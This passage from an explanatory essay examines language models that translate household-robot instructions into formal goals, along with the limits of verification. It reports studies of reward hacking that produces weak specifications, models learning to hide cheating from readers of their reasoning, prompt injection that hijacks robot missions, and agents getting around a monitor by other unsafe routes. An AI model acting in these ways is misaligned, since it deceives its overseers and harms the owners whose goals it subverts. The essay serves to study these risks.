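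These results show that a frontier model's errors can favour particular outcomes and that its written reasoning may contradict this, but not that a model would leave a rule like "never enter the bedroom" out of a formal goal. Betley and colleagues designed the tasks to reveal bias, many of the effects were small, and none of the tasks involved formal goals. An estimate of giraffe spots also leaves much more room for adjustment than the bedroom rule does. The risk is probably greater for vague instructions, such as "drive considerately", where many translations are defensible.

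Training can also lead a model to favour weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model rewarded for programs that passed a verifier learned to write very short ones, some of which only called existing code that already gave the answer. The verifier correctly accepted them because the specifications were too weak to define the task. The model didn't write those specifications, but a similar reward can encourage a translator to write weak ones, as described earlier.

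Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal cheating, because earlier research found that models can learn to hide it. Partly for this reason, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a system that audits the submitted program instead of the reasoning. If the audit and the verifier disagree, the audit's result overrides the verifier's.

A second model doesn't necessarily provide an independent check either. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue, as part of a hypothesis about reward hacking in general, that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other during training until they share blind spots. In a translation pipeline, a critic trained alongside the translator might learn to accept the translator's habitual omissions.

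### Text planted by somebody else

An outsider could also cause an error deliberately. A robot's language model may read text from camera images, web pages or its own memory as well as the user's instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants text in one of these other sources that the model mistakes for an instruction.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested such attacks on a simulated team of robots. The planted text reduced the number of completed tasks and triggered actions the attacker wanted. In some cases, the affected robot passed those actions to its teammates and still completed its legitimate task. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) warns that rewording an instruction or adding confusing text can also make a model misinterpret the main task.

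In these experiments the language models planned the robots' actions themselves. A translator that reads the same kinds of text is probably vulnerable too, but the experiments don't show how often planted text would change a formal goal. One advantage of using a translator is that people can read the altered goal before the robot acts. They would have to check the mission as well as the safety rules, because a robot can obey every safety rule while carrying out a mission its owner didn't choose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls this danger "safety-compliant mission hijacking".

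### Safety cases built on specifications

Some researchers want to use formal specifications for much more than household tasks. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that the only way to guarantee control over advanced AI is to build it so that it provably satisfies human-specified requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework that combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally.

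Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a specification from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where it encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 2, the specification is in English and an opaque AI system interprets it. At level 5, an AI system writes the specification and people audit every part. An AI system is involved at both levels, so the main difference is the audit. A translated goal that nobody reads is therefore much closer to level 2 than to level 5, even though it is formal.

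Even an audit that checks every part of a specification can miss a condition that was left out. The best reply is that AI systems can help find such omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to criticise proposed specifications and to find cases where two candidates differ. Comparing candidates works well if at least one of them contains the missing condition.

They also describe how to train a translator for mathematics. A translated statement would count as correct if a program can prove it and if, like the original, it helps to prove other statements. The second condition discourages weak translations, because a trivial theorem rarely helps to prove anything else. That condition would be hard to apply to a household rule such as "never enter the bedroom", which nobody uses to prove theorems. Kim and colleagues point out a gap in the framework, which is that a proof certificate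 doesn't cover the translation from English.

Critics doubt that people can produce adequate specifications. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. A proof that a machine will do no harm is worth little unless somebody has defined "harm" precisely. He points out that verifying software for the Perseverance Mars lander proved nothing about the landing itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated.

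One reader objected that Dickson attacked a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Some of their examples are narrow, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also defends a more limited goal, in which a specification can name the states that a system must avoid in one setting without capturing all human values. The world model can be approximate if it errs on the side of caution, and monitoring can trigger a backup system when reality differs from the model.

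In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds replies that supporters exclude open domains such as natural language when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but point to AI systems in general when they argue that it is important. The dispute is relevant to translators because they turn instructions in ordinary language into goals in a closed domain that a planner can handle, such as the rooms and doors of a house.

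These objections also apply to human authors, so they don't show that a model is a worse author. The author's typical errors matter more, though, because the objections show that complete checks will be rare. Ammann recommends AI assistants for writing world models but opposes full automation, because mistakes or misalignment, including deliberate scheming, could then introduce errors.

She also describes a way to limit what an untrustworthy AI system can do when it solves a problem. If people require a proof that a solution is both correct and the only correct one, the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. This doesn't work directly for a translator, because "correct" would have to refer to a formal specification, and the translator's job is to write one. Developers could get a similar effect by having the translator choose from a short list of goals that people have already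 checked, which would stop it from writing a new goal, though it could still pick the wrong one.

### Models suggest and verifiers decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes that a language model suggest plans and supply approximate knowledge about the task, while external verifiers use an explicit model of the task to decide whether each plan is acceptable. Bad proposals waste time, but a sound verifier rejects them, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the plan.

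The newer results from Corrêa and colleagues have overtaken the first half of the title, but not the case for external verification.

But the verifier also needs a goal and a domain file. If the language model wrote those too, the verifier checks the plan against the model's own standard. Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that they treat a model's knowledge as approximate and warn against confusing it with the ability to produce executable plans. On this view, a generated domain file is a draft for somebody to correct, as the graduate students did in Guan and colleagues' trial.

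External checks can also fail if they are too narrow. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study where a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of most of the survey's main findings as very low, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

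The division of labour works best for rules that don't pass through the translator. The owner of the household robot could have an engineer write the bedroom rule once, in PDDL3 or temporal logic, and store it where the language model can't change it. A verifier would then test every plan against it. If the engineer's version and the map were right, it would no longer matter for this rule who wrote the goal. It would still matter for the errand, since a plan can obey the bedroom rule and still take the bottle to the wrong room.
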